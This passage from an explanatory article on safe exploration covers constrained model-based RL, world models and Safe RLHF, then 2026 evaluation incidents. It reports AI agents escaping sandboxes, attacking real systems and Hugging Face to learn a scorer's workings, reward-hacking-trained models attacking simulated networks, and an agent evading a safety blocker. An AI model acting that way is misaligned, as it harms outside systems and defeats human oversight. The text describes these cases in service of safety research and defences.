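A learned model can also produce extra training data for an ordinary policy. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, combine CPO with imagined trajectories and work out how model errors affect the constraint. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, they prove

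J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + predicted change + 4δε/(1 − γ)

where the predicted change comes from the model, δ is the largest error in the cost network's one-step predictions under the model, and

ε = ε_π ε_m + (γ/(1 − γ)) (ε_π² + 2ε_π ε_m)

Here ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' actions in any state, and ε_m is the largest distance between the true and predicted next states.

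If the policy doesn't change, ε_π is zero and model errors don't matter, because the cost of the old policy is known from real data. For γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, a perfect model gives an error term of about 4δ. A model error of 0.01 raises it to about 12δ. Keeping policy changes small therefore protects against a bad model as well as against the errors that CPO's trust region was designed to limit.

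The worst case over all states is impossible to calculate and would rule out most updates, so the practical algorithm, CMBPO, limits averages instead and loses the guarantee. It estimates model error from the disagreement between several networks and mixes in more real data when that disagreement rises. Errors build up because each prediction starts from the last one, so CMBPO also ends an imagined trajectory once the accumulated disagreement reaches a threshold.

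CMBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than the model-free methods on three simulated running tasks. The table shows the total cost each method incurred before it found a policy that met the constraint and reached a given reward.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot between walls | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
| Two-legged runner behind an obstacle | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
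| Four-legged robot on a circular track | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

During training, CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less well than the other constrained methods, but it caused less harm overall because its training was much shorter. The researchers also made the task easier by supplying the cost function, so the model had to learn how the robot moves and what reward it earns, but not which situations are costly. CMBPO did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot sees only part of its surroundings, and Zanger and colleagues regard this as its main limitation.

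### World models

Newer methods use world models, which compress observations into a short internal description and predict how it will change. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) explain in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that an agent must visit potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate world model, but could avoid every violation only if it knew all the hazards beforehand.

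The method, SPOWL, trains a cautious policy and also predicts the outcomes of plans three steps ahead. It follows a plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's and its predicted cost is no higher. The table shows results for the point robot's easier goal task after 5 million steps. I multiplied the reported cost rates by the number of steps to get the total costs.

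| Method | Reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer (another world-model method) | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| CPO | 19.2 | 31.0 | 137,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5 | 19.7 | 180,500 |
| TD-MPC2 (ignores cost) | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |

SPOWL's final policy is far safer than the ones it used during training. If every training episode had incurred the final policy's cost of 1.5, the total over 5 million steps would have been only 7,500, so almost nine tenths of the actual total came from learning. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and name them as the next problem to solve. On the button-pressing task, SafeDreamer's training cost was about 40% lower than SPOWL's, but SafeDreamer earned almost no reward.

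Some papers report no violations during training. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained entirely inside a learned simulator entered no unsafe states, while a standard algorithm acting in the real task environment spent about 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe. This comparison covers only the policy's training, and whether the whole process was harmless depends on how the simulator's data was collected. For example, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 30,000 random steps in the environment, without ensuring they are safe, to train its world model and cost model before using them.

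*SafeDojo* (2026) generates such data in a video model that predicts what a robot's camera would see. It uses the data to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and a Lagrangian multiplier balances completing the task against avoiding obstacles.

For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained the video model and the collision predictor on 1,500 trajectories, half of which contained collisions. All the collisions happened in a conventional robot simulator. To adapt to a real robot arm, they added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so no real arm had to hit anything during training. The policy therefore learned about collisions from a video model, which had learned about them from a simulator that engineers built from known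 physics.

In the final test, on a real arm, the policy completed 76% of trials across five tasks, but only 70% without a collision. This was better than every other method tested, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials. In simulation, the best earlier method completed 45% of tasks without a collision, and the new one completed 53%. When obstacles stood in places not seen in training, the two were practically equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

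Inside the video model, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit of 0.2. Each trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest predicted collision probabilities. According to the paper, meeting this limit does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

### Text that nobody acts on

For a language model, trying an unsafe action may mean writing a dangerous answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes answers to prompts, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety constraint to this process. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the helpfulness judgements are used to train a reward model and the harmlessness judgements a cost model. A Lagrangian method then raises the reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit.

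If the language model writes instructions for making a poison during this training, the cost model returns a high number and the update makes such answers less likely. If the cost model is right, the trial yields the same information as it would in a conversation with a user. It does almost none of the harm, because nobody receives the instructions. The remaining harm is to the people who label harmful answers for the cost model, since they have to read them.

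The cost model serves as the simulator here and has the same weakness. If it assigns a low cost to a dangerous answer in an unfamiliar style, training can push the language model towards that style, just as the cart learned to drive at medium speed too often.

A language model agent can use tools to run programs, send requests and change files, so a harmful command may do damage as soon as the agent writes it. Developers can avoid this by simulating the tools.

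Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat to get a high score. It then put the model in simulated computer networks, where another language model wrote the response to every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers learned what the model might do to real systems without putting any at risk.

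### When the sandbox is open

Simulated responses are only as accurate as the model that generates them, so developers also run agents on real software inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents' commands are real, and only the isolation keeps them from affecting anyone else. In the summer of 2026, several evaluations affected outside systems.

| Incident | Internet access | What went wrong |
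|---|---|---|
| Three cases Anthropic reported on 30 July | Open by mistake | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported on 4 August | Given deliberately | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online |
| OpenAI test in July | Closed | Agents escaped through an unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face |

The Claude models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks so that testers could measure their capabilities. In the July cases, an outside company's environment was connected to the internet although the testers had told Claude that it wasn't. According to Anthropic, the models did not need to break out of anything. In those cases the isolation failed, and the models were also ready to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The institute's test had no isolation, and the model did more than it was allowed to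 do. OpenAI's case is the only one in which the agents broke out of a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed.

None of these incidents shows that learning requires unsafe actions. They happened in evaluations, which measure a model as it is, rather than in training runs, which try actions to improve a later policy. But an agent can also explore within a single run, like a cart that tests its brakes before choosing a speed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI published an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), reports that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's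 scorer worked. This is exploration in the sense used here, because the agents took harmful actions to get information that would help them with the task.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments, which reward cheating or can't be solved without it, partly caused its own incidents. The experiment with 80 such environments supports this by showing that they can make a model willing to attack systems for a better score. It doesn't show that these environments caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

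A policy also can't treat two situations differently if its observations are the same in both. If training makes a harmful command likely in a simulated network, the command is just as likely in a real network that produces the same observations. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests a similar problem. The models had been led to expect a simulation, and when they encountered evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. One fictional target shared its name with a real website.

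Testers run these evaluations thousands of times, so rare behaviour matters. If an agent leaves its permitted targets in one run out of 1,000, the chance that it never does so in 5,000 runs is below 1%. A misconfigured network would let all of those attempts through, because the same mistake affects every run, and a second barrier would help only if it didn't share that mistake.

### Pauses and new rules

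After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has since resumed both kinds of evaluation.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, although the reported incidents had not happened in training. Most of this training has resumed with a similar classifier, but at the end of August some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. The classifier used in training is close to the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues used in Atari games, where the agent eventually found a corner of the screen that the Blocker misjudged.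 Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

In April, Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating and tasks that didn't work. It reinstated them after repairs, but says flawed environments can still get past its checks, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

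Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to find out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of bounds.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
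- The prompt states what the model may and may not do. It should say "You should not access the internet", which remains valid if the network turns out to be open, and not "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stops any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

Testers must also find out whether the model can escape the sandbox. They first ask it to look for weaknesses in the configuration, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. This test itself involves trying an unsafe action, so Anthropic wants people to supervise it closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox.
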